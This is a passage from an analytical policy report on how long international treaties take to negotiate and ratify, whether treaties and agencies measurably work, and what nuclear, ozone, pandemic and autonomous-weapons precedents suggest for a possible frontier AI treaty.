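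Reducing the number of parties to two thus shortens the talks but does not remove the risk that one side never ratifies. In a sample of 270 trade agreements, Wüthrich's *Seeking Domestic Approval* (2020) finds that strict formal requirements and additional partner states lengthen ratification, but that the depth of the agreement does not. Wüthrich explains the finding on depth by arguing that negotiators anticipate opposition at home and deal with it during the talks. Mölders (2016), however, finds that deeper agreements take longer both to negotiate and to ratify.

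When a treaty involves many states, its date of entry into force depends heavily on how many ratifications it requires. *3000 days and still counting* (Larouche-Maltais and Abdellatif, 2023) reports that the WTO's agreement on simpler customs procedures needed acceptance by two-thirds of the members, which took 27 months. Hong Kong accepted it in 11 days and the United States in 57. Developed countries averaged 359 days, developing countries 832, and the least developed countries 1,278. An AI treaty that took effect once a few named states had ratified it would not have to wait for the slowest members, but any one of the named states could stop it from taking effect.

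### Adding up the stages

The table combines these figures for two hypothetical treaties. It leaves out the years of discussion that can come before formal talks, a stage that took longest for the High Seas Treaty.

| Stage | Two states | About a hundred states |
|---|---|---|
| Formal talks | 18 months, the average for American trade deals, most of which have a single partner | 74 months, as in the Tokyo Round |
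| Signature or adoption to entry into force | 24 months, by which time half of investment treaties have both ratifications | 27 months, as for the WTO customs agreement |
| Total | 42 months | 101 months |
| Total if an expiry date halves the talks | 33 months | 64 months |

The two-state total combines figures from two different kinds of treaty, and adding an average to a median is not strictly correct, but the result is close to the 45 months that Freund and McDaniel's data give for the whole process in American trade deals. The total for a hundred states is less reliable because it is based on one negotiation and one ratification. It would be 64 months if the negotiation had taken 37 months, as the Kennedy Round did, and 122 months if ratification had instead taken the four years that recent environmental treaties have needed after signature.

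An expiry date shortens the process by 37 months for the larger treaty but by only nine for the smaller one, where more than half the time passes after signature. Two governments in a hurry would save more time by ratifying faster, or by making an agreement that their leaders could put into effect without a legislative vote.

### Failed talks and missing urgency

Moser and Rose's sample of 88 agreements includes only signed ones, so their model estimates how long successful talks take. It does not estimate how likely talks are to succeed, which is at least as important for AI.

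Konken studied 68 attempts by the United States and Canada to negotiate trade agreements between 1980 and 2020. She counted an attempt as a failure if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no recorded plan to meet in the next 12. By that standard, 46 per cent failed. The failed attempts lasted 37 months on average and involved about ten parties, while the rest lasted 22 months and involved about three. Nearly all the failures occurred during the talks rather than in a ratification vote. In *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, Konken and Lee (2020) put the failure rate for the two countries' investment treaties at 33 per cent. The *Trade Bargaining Dataset* has similar records for 23 countries in the Indo-Pacific.

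Leaving out failures makes diplomacy look much faster than it is. The median successful trade negotiation takes about 21 months. If 46 of every 100 attempts fail, only 27 produce a signed agreement within that time, half of the 54 that eventually succeed. This estimate is rough because the failure rate and the median come from different samples.

Estimates based on trade data could be too short or too long for AI agreements. AI talks could well take longer than trade talks, because trade negotiators can copy clauses from earlier agreements and rarely have to ask a rival to open its military secrets to inspection. But some AI agreements could be quicker, since a trade deal may cover thousands of products and upset many organised industries, while an agreement to report serious AI incidents could fit on a few pages.

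Urgency is even harder to account for. Freund and McDaniel come closest to measuring it. According to the World Economic Forum (2016), they found that American trade deals signed in a presidential election year took about 40 per cent less time than the others. They suggest this is because presidents want to finish what they started and leave a legacy. But the sample was only twenty deals, and election timing is a poor proxy for the urgency created by a shared danger. Simsek and Yildiz describe the tendency to delay agreement until just before a deadline as one of the most robust regularities in bargaining. A deadline may therefore shorten talks that would otherwise have dragged on, but it also gives negotiators little reason to settle early.

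Indirect evidence suggests that states may take longer to reach a deal when they can manage without one. Lechner and Wüthrich find that WTO members negotiate trade agreements more slowly than non-members, possibly because members keep the benefits of the world trading system if the talks fail. Konken finds that negotiations became more likely to fail as the United States and Canada accumulated agreements, and argues that each further failure did them less harm. If the same holds for AI, talks will stay slow as long as governments find it tolerable to have no treaty, and could speed up sharply when that changes.

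Neither Moser and Rose nor Lechner and Wüthrich include a variable for how soon governments expected harm if they failed to agree. In a dataset like theirs, the convention that states adopted within five months of Chernobyl would look like an unexplained outlier, because the data would not include the governments' reason for hurrying.

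## Statistical studies of whether treaties and agencies work

An agreement can enter into force without changing anything. To measure its effect, researchers have to estimate what states would have done without it, which nobody can observe. They have produced a few hundred studies of the effects of particular treaties, and one team spent ten years compiling them.

### The evidence on 53 treaties

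Hoffman and colleagues' 2022 paper, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, uses a method from medicine. There, a systematic review gathers every study of a treatment that meets rules fixed in advance, and a meta-analysis combines the numbers. The team wrote on the website Democracy Without Borders that it searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, told the magazine Nautilus that only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

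The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the amount by which chance would typically shift the estimate). For example, one study might find that a treaty raised trade by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 4, and another that a treaty cut child labour by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Both would have a Z-statistic of 2.5. However, a Z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With a quarter as much data, the standard error in the second study would double and its Z-statistic would fall to 1.25, even though the treaty would have reduced child labour by the same amount.

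Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, their summary for policymakers, that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was also linked to lower rates of child labour, an outcome outside its own field. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was linked to more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit because they face little penalty for breaking them.

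The team had set out its comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of countries in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. This makes it less likely that the team chose them because the results looked striking.

### Security treaties and enforcement

Security is the policy area closest to frontier AI, and there is little evidence on it. ABC 17 News reports that the sample had five environmental treaties and 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security combined. If the 28 were split equally among those four areas, seven would be security treaties. The 82 studies are also spread across all six policy areas.

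The outcomes that matter in security, such as wars and new nuclear powers, are also rare, which makes standard errors large and Z-statistics small even when a treaty has had a large effect. So when a study finds no measurable effect, that is weak evidence that security treaties fail. Poirier and Hoffman allow for this when they write that many treaties outside trade either have not worked or lack rigorous studies that could show a benefit.

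The review also left out treaties between only two countries, including the American–Soviet agreements on nuclear weapons, which are the closest precedents for a deal on frontier AI between the United States and China.

Enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results outside trade and finance. The team defined enforcement as penalties written into the treaty, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from its governing bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

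The counts in ABC 17 News show that this widely noted finding is based on little evidence. Outside trade, two of the five environmental treaties had an enforcement mechanism and none of the 28 treaties in the other four areas did, so the comparison is between two environmental treaties and 31 other treaties. It can't show how well an enforced security treaty works, because the sample had none. The theory of free riding is a better reason to want penalties in an AI treaty than this statistic.

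Treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries also seemed to be more effective than those negotiated by hundreds. Poirier and Hoffman call the pattern suggestive and propose that large conferences weaken a text until everyone can accept it. This is plausible, but policy area may explain part of the difference, because the forums that did well were economic ones such as the World Trade Organization, and those that did badly were UN agencies and human rights bodies.

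### The selection problem

States choose whether to join treaties. If those that join differ from those that stay out, a simple comparison of the two groups mixes the treaty's effect with the existing differences. Statisticians call this selection bias, and it can make a treaty look better or worse than it is. The table shows an invented example of each, with rates giving the share of states that break the treaty's rules.

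| Who joins | Joiners' rate without the treaty | Joiners' rate with the treaty | Outsiders' rate | True effect | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that would obey anyway | 10% | 10% | 60% | None | 50 points better |
| States with a serious problem | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20 points better | 20 points worse |

The first row puts in statistical terms the argument by Downs and colleagues that states sign what they already intend to do. The second resembles a drug trial in which sick people choose the drug and healthy people decline it, an analogy from *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005). This kind of selection may explain some of the apparent harm done by human rights treaties.

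Von Stein tested the first possibility on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Governments that accept this article promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for countries that had not.

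Much of the improvement came before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years beforehand. After allowing for economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish countries in those four years from countries that had already signed. The IMF encouraged this order, since it usually pressed governments to accept the article only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

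Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as economic growth, but not directly for a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein's model tries to deal with this by treating signing and restricting as two linked tendencies:

signing = θ + wγ + μ

restricting = α + xβ + ε

Here w and x are measured conditions, γ and β are their weights, θ and α are starting levels, and μ and ε stand for everything unmeasured. Standard methods assume that μ and ε are unrelated. If an unmeasured commitment makes a government keener to sign and less inclined to restrict, μ and ε are negatively correlated, and the treaty effect estimated by standard methods includes the effect of that commitment. Von Stein estimated separate restriction equations for signatories and non-signatories. The correlation between μ and ε was −0.53 among signatories and −0.34 among non-signatories, but the second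 estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

Von Stein found that selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the treaty's apparent effect in a standard model. After accounting for selection, signing lowered the chance of new restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them. It had almost no effect in the second year, compared with an estimated 23 points in the standard model.

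The political scientist Beth Simmons, whose earlier estimate von Stein was revising, replied in the same issue of the journal. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that selection bias is a real problem but point out that a treaty can both screen its members and constrain them. They argue that selection explains little of the gap between the two sets of results, and they object that von Stein's method needs strong assumptions about how unmeasured factors are distributed. This objection is serious because nobody can check those assumptions. But the sharp change before signature doesn't depend on the model, and it is good evidence that a simple before-and-after comparison around the signing date would mislead.

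In the review by Hoffman and colleagues, treaties had larger effects in studies that measured them from signature than in those that measured them from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiations may influence governments more than the later legal duty does. That would help with AI, because some of a treaty's benefit would come before ratification, which is slow. But the same pattern would appear if governments reformed first and signed afterwards. In von Stein's data, countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse in later years.

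If Article VIII mainly screens governments, it is still useful, because joining is demanding enough to show investors which governments are serious. An AI agreement with strict entry conditions could likewise help governments decide whom to trust with sensitive safety research. Screening would do much less to reduce the danger from frontier AI, since the state that most needs restraining may stay out.

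### The estimate for the Non-Proliferation Treaty

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu 2016), the best-known attempt to allow for selection in a security treaty, gives a much more hopeful answer. It examines the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. It counts 13 earlier statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

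Their own design compares country-years, meaning one country in one year. They first estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances. They then matched country-years inside the treaty with country-years outside it in which the country had seemed about as likely to ratify. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

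Matching works only on what researchers can measure, and governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide that. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes three kinds of member. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then blocked them. A third kind joined under one government and regretted it under the next. The treaty restrains only the second and third kinds, but all three look alike in the data. Historians also disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and there are so few cases that recoding a handful can change a result.

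CSIS nevertheless considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far. Fuhrmann and Lupu's tests show that a hidden difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. The treaty therefore probably reduced proliferation, but by how much is much less certain. CSIS suspects that statistics may never settle the matter, because a country's decision to join is so closely tied to whether it wants weapons. It recommends close study of individual countries.

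For frontier AI, this estimate deserves at least as much weight as the larger review's average for security treaties, because it concerns a dangerous technology with civilian uses and a treaty backed by inspections. The comparison with AI is weakest on enforcement. Powerful states were willing to punish others for seeking nuclear weapons, but an AI treaty would have to restrain the most powerful states themselves.

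### Agencies that exist without working

Treaties often create a secretariat and regular meetings, which can continue whether or not they achieve anything. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* describes a commentary in Nature by Kim and Bridgewater, who call this "institutional paralysis". Writing after talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, they judge that most global environmental treaties have been ineffective. This agrees with the review by Hoffman and colleagues, but it is an expert judgement, not a new statistical estimate.

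In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) followed seventy international organisations from 1948 to 2013, all of which promote free trade among their members. About 52 per cent were alive and 10 per cent were dead. The other 38 per cent were what Gray calls zombies, which kept their offices open and held meetings but made little progress towards their goals.

Gray classified each organisation as alive, dead or a zombie in each year. An organisation was dead if the standard reference work, the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, omitted it or listed it as inactive. For active organisations, Gray compared trade among members with the prediction of a gravity model, which estimates trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and features such as a shared language. An organisation that met at least once a year was alive if its members traded at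 least as much as predicted, and a zombie if they traded less.

Organisations could also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, counted as a zombie from 1994, when conflict among its members stopped its summits, and as alive again in 2013.

The trade test is crude. Members may trade a lot for reasons unrelated to the organisation, or trade little because of a war it could not have prevented. An organisation that fails the test may also be useful in other ways. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, never did much for trade but became effective at peacekeeping. Still, Gray's coding agrees well with three earlier sets of ratings, one of which Gray helped to compile.

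Gray found that international organizations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats had real authority to act and their headquarters were in cities where capable people wanted to live. Gray measured each city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its own staff there, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50 per cent in Freetown. An AI agency would compete for staff with AI companies as well as other international bodies, so a pleasant city would probably not be enough. Governments that want the agency to understand frontier models would have to pay unusually well or borrow experts from industry, which creates conflicts of interest.

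These shares should not be applied to AI, because every organisation in the sample was economic. The death rate looks higher over a longer period and across all subjects. *Death of international organizations* finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2015 have ceased to exist.

No gravity model exists for AI safety, so researchers could not apply Gray's second test to an AI agency. A later policy brief by Gray for the United Nations University offers a more practical method, which compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. Researchers could use it to tell whether an AI agency was declining, but not whether the agency had made anyone safer.

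### From past averages to one AI treaty

The averages justify a sceptical starting point. The general record of treaties gives no reason to expect an AI treaty to succeed, except perhaps one that works mainly through trade. Proponents need to point to particular features of their proposal, such as credible penalties or a small group of parties with strong reasons to comply.

The averages do not give the probability that an AI treaty will fail. An average effect near zero could mean that every treaty did nothing, or that some did a great deal of good and others did harm. In a meta-analysis, the likely range for the next treaty is therefore wider than the likely range for the average. It is approximately

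average ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²)

where SE is the standard error of the average and τ measures how much the true effects differ between treaties. Suppose the average effect is 0.1 on some common scale, SE is 0.1 and τ is 0.5. The average probably lies between −0.1 and 0.3, which looks like failure. The effect of the next treaty could be anywhere from −0.9 to 1.1. More studies would shrink SE, but they would not shrink τ, so even a perfectly known average could leave the next case wide open.

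Poirier and Hoffman go further and advise that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. The advice is sensible for a limit on training frontier models, mainly because the temptation to cheat would be strong. It is much less suited to a duty to report serious incidents, because states usually have little to gain by ignoring a warning. One timely warning could also justify the whole agreement without showing up in a statistical average.

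The type of AI agreement also affects which past results are relevant. An agreement between two governments to accept each other's safety tests, so that companies could test once and sell in both markets, would be much like a trade treaty, and firms would want it to work. An agreement to cap capabilities would be more like the NPT.

Analysts also need to separate the value of a policy from the value of a treaty that promotes it. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* notes that researchers already knew many tobacco policies work in the countries that adopt them, but not whether the decision to adopt a treaty had reduced smoking worldwide. Similarly, evidence that safety tests for AI work would not show that a treaty requiring them works.

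Fuhrmann and Lupu published their estimate nearly half a century after states signed the NPT. Researchers would need to evaluate an AI treaty much sooner. Von Stein's study suggests that they would need to start recording, before negotiations begin, which tests developers run and which incidents they report, because its most telling evidence was what governments did in the years before they signed.

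## Historical cases: nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, pandemics and autonomous weapons

Case histories can show the order of events that averages over many treaties leave out: who proposed an agreement, what held it up, and what finally moved governments to act. People arguing about AI keep returning to the same few cases. Efforts to control nuclear weapons and to protect the ozone layer both led to binding limits. Governments have adopted a pandemic treaty, but no state can join it yet. After twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons, they have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

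### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Less than six months later, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create a commission on atomic energy. In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the commission that an international authority control the world's uranium and hold a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

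Within days, the Soviet Union responded by proposing the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy the weapons before discussing controls. The commission endorsed the American plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

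*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects the explanations that AI researchers have given for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe point to rising Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

Soviet leaders had grounds for that suspicion. During the transition they would have had to admit inspectors and stop their own programme while the United States kept its bombs. Even if it later gave them up, the United States would still know how to make more. A fairer timetable might still have failed, since Stalin was already building a bomb and may have refused any inspection. But Boudreaux and colleagues sensibly conclude that an AI proposal that freezes one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals.

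### The atomic agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Later efforts were less ambitious. President Eisenhower proposed an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 1953, and it was established in July 1957, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. Its job was to promote peaceful nuclear technology and oversee how that technology was used. It had no power over the weapons of the three states that had the bomb by then.

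The Non-Proliferation Treaty took much longer. Ireland proposed the first UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958, and the treaty entered into force in March 1970. Almost seven of those eleven years passed before either superpower submitted a draft. The United States did so in August 1965 and the Soviet Union a month later. It took two more years to produce identical drafts, ten months to finish the text and open it for signature, and another twenty to collect the ratifications.

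The whole process took about 55 months from the first American draft. That is about a year longer than the 42 months estimated from trade and investment data for a treaty between two states, even though the two governments that mattered most wanted this treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it mainly restrained other states. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in preventing other states from getting nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, five states kept their weapons and promised to pursue disarmament, while the rest agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

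The closest AI equivalent would be a treaty in which the United States and China kept their frontier models and other countries agreed not to build any. Those two countries might find that quite easy to accept. It would slow the spread of dangerous systems but would not restrict the most capable ones.

The rule for entry into force also helped. The treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states, so it could take effect without France and China, which joined only in 1992. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has a much longer list of states that must ratify it. It has never entered into force, and the Arms Control Association counts China, India, Pakistan and the United States among the listed states that have not ratified.

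Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although nearly thirty could build them. Statistical estimates suggest that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, but American and Soviet alliances probably also mattered a good deal, because they protected many countries that might otherwise have wanted a bomb.

### Inspections after Iraq

Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted IAEA inspections while it secretly worked on a bomb. Inspectors mostly visited the sites that Iraq had declared, and the weapons work went on elsewhere. Its extent became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency did not adopt stronger verification rules until May 1997, six years after that discovery and 27 years after the treaty took effect. These rules, called the Model Additional Protocol, give inspectors more power to look for hidden activity, but each state can still decide whether to accept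 them.

An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would have the same weakness. States could also withdraw from it. A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

States have found it very hard to keep the treaty up to date by consensus at its review conferences, which they hold about every five years. According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, only one of the first ten conferences, in 2000, agreed on a complete final document without caveats. By the next conference, several nuclear-armed states had disowned the disarmament steps in the 2000 document. Other conferences ended with looser forms of agreement. The president of the 1975 conference largely wrote its declaration himself, and delegations attached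 their reservations. In 1985, states recorded their disagreement over a test ban inside the final document, which one scholar called a "bogus consensus".

The latest NPT review conference, in May 2026, ended in deadlock over Iran (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). The 2015 and 2022 conferences failed because of disputes over other regional issues. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty remains in force, with about 190 parties, because states made it permanent in 1995. Its central promise has not needed updating, since nuclear weapons are much the same now as in 1968. A treaty that defined frontier AI by today's models would need updating, so it could not survive decades of failed reviews as well.

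### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break down and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but governments did not reach an international agreement until the Vienna Convention of March 1985. This framework committed them to do research and share information but set no limits on CFCs.

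Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments agreed to this based on a well-supported theory, before they had proof. Many scientists already suspected that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole, but the decisive measurements came out only after the negotiators had finished.

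The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, but those states had to account for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold for computing power, so that it could not take effect without the leading developers' home countries.

Treaty lawyers know the protocol best for the way its parties can tighten its limits. Expert panels reassess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Parties can then propose an "adjustment", a stricter limit on a chemical the protocol already covers, and must circulate it six months before they meet. They try to agree by consensus. If they cannot, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment. Under the 1987 rules, that majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. It must now include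 a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new limit binds every party six months after the formal notice, including any that voted against it, and no legislature has to ratify it.

The parties have relied on consensus in practice, but the possibility of a vote makes it harder for one country to hold out. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

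The clause does not apply to chemicals that the protocol does not yet cover. Adding one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. At the London meeting in June 1990, parties agreed on both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect in about eight months and the amendment in about twenty-five.

This difference matters for AI because developers keep finding new ways to make models more capable. A clause modelled on the ozone treaty could let the parties quickly lower a threshold for training compute. But if the danger had shifted to the computing that models use while they answer, the parties would need an amendment and would have to wait for states to ratify it. To avoid that delay, drafters would have to let the parties change what they measure as well as the threshold, which would require considerably more trust from states.

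Other conditions were also favourable. A few firms made most of the CFCs, officials could measure production in tonnes, and the largest producer, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but no safe substitute is available. The ozone layer could also recover despite a long delay. Binding limits took effect more than fourteen years after the first warning, and scientists expect the Antarctic hole to heal only in the 2060s. It is uncertain whether recovery would still be possible after a similar delay in limiting AI.

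### The Pandemic Agreement

In March 2021 more than twenty heads of state and government joined the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) in calling for a pandemic treaty. That December, WHO's members agreed to negotiate one and set a deadline of May 2024, which they missed. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO.

They did so by leaving the hardest subject, which diplomats call pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that others developed from them. Many poorer countries waited a long time for Covid-19 vaccines and want a guarantee of access before they share anything.

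In their *Open Letter to Leaders of G7, G20, Brics and All Nations* (allAfrica, 2026), WHO and Brazil reminded world leaders that states cannot bring the agreement into force until they finish the annex. They asked leaders to treat 17 July 2026 as a deadline, but it passed without a deal. At the September round, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and to whom an advisory group would report. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush.

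The central dispute is whether countries must share samples and data before manufacturers commit to sharing benefits. African governments have proposed that samples and data stay with the countries or regions that supply them, and that manufacturers sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before they get access. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quotes Algeria's objection to "access by design and benefit by convenience". The worry is reasonable, because a country loses its bargaining power once it has handed over a virus.

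After a two-week round in November, the Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, but nine rounds since July 2025 have produced no agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Three more are due between January and March, and the new target is May 2027. Sixty states must then ratify. If that takes two years, as it did for the High Seas Treaty, the Pandemic Agreement will take effect around mid-2029, more than eight years after leaders proposed it. Despite the long process, its aims are modest. It mainly covers sharing and preparation, and it gives WHO no authority to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

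States amended the existing rules on disease outbreaks, the International Health Regulations, much faster. They adopted the amendments in June 2024, and these took effect in September 2025 for every member that had not formally rejected them. The United States rejected them. Under an opt-out rule, one slow parliament can't delay everyone, but a government can still choose to stay out. For AI, such a rule would suit a duty to report incidents much better than a limit that depends on American participation.

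The Pandemic Agreement also differs from the ozone treaties in what states postponed. The Vienna Convention could take effect without limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and parties could start work under it. In the Pandemic Agreement, states postponed a part that has to be settled before the rest can proceed. A framework convention on AI would save time only if its first stage could operate on its own.

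### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. States discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework convention with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The discussions began in 2013, according to a report from the RCRC Conference (2022), a Red Cross and Red Crescent meeting. The first meeting devoted to these weapons took place in May 2014.

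The states decide by consensus, so each has a veto. They adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the 2021 review conference a missed opportunity. In October 2023, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC president called for a treaty by 2026, according to Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They repeated the appeal in August 2026 and warned that weapons were developing at "record speed", as ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports.

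The next review conference met that November. Peru's ambassador had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. In late October, 163 countries had voted at the UN for a resolution on the subject.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the draft text through the final night. Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but the changes in wording are informative regardless. On Friday afternoon, the draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". After several rewrites, it proposed only an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. By about two in the morning, it said states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the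 words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The final decision gives a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft a text, and leaves open whether the text will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

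The Swiss description overstates the progress. Since 2023 the same group had already had the task of formulating elements of an instrument, without deciding what kind. It may now write the instrument itself, which is some progress, but Russia and the United States can still block any binding version in 2028. Neither loses much if the talks continue for a long time, and the majority gave up phrase after phrase to keep them in the talks.

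Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they concluded the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines about fourteen months after Canada invited them to do so. A UN committee voted in October 2016 to start negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and 122 states adopted the text in July 2017. Both negotiations went fast because the states with the most to give up stayed away or could not block them. No nuclear-armed state has joined the prohibition treaty. A majority of states could write an AI treaty just as quickly, and it might influence opinion, but the leading AI countries would probably stay out.

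### The United Nations Charter

States founded the United Nations in only fourteen months. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drafted the outline at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, between August and October 1944. Fifty states met in San Francisco on 25 April 1945 and signed the Charter on 26 June. It entered into force on 24 October.

Governments created the United Nations quickly partly because a world war had convinced them that they needed a new organisation. American officials had also been planning since the early 1940s and could learn from the League of Nations. The great powers settled the main terms among themselves, gave each permanent member a veto, and left smaller states little choice. In 1946 Baruch wanted to suspend this veto, which had made the Charter acceptable to the Soviet Union a year earlier. States signed the Charter six weeks before Hiroshima, so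 it does not mention nuclear weapons, which would dominate international security for the next half-century.

### Whether a catastrophe has to come first

These cases give only mixed support to Chesterman's view that large institutional changes need a crisis. The table compares the delay in each case between strong evidence of a danger and an agreement in effect. The starting dates involve some judgement. For example, the delay for the Non-Proliferation Treaty is about twenty years if counted from the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 instead of from Hiroshima.

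| Agreement | Level of ambition | Strong evidence of danger | In effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Verification of civilian activity | August 1945 | July 1957 | 12 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Binding limits on most states | August 1945 | March 1970 | 24½ years |
| Model Additional Protocol | Stronger verification, if a state accepts it | 1991 | May 1997 (model text adopted) | 6 years |
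| Montreal Protocol | Binding limits | June 1974 | January 1989 | 14½ years |
| Pandemic Agreement | Mainly sharing information and materials | Early 2020 | Not yet | Nearly 7 years so far |
| Autonomous weapons | Binding limits, not achieved | Disputed | Nothing binding | 12½ years of talks so far |

A catastrophe does not guarantee that an international agreement will take effect. Hiroshima led governments to consider the Baruch Plan seriously, and Zaidi and Dafoe find that from 1944 to 1951 governments considered ideas that would normally have looked extreme, but the plan still failed. Covid-19 killed up to twenty million people, according to estimates cited by WHO and Brazil, and the resulting treaty is not yet in force.

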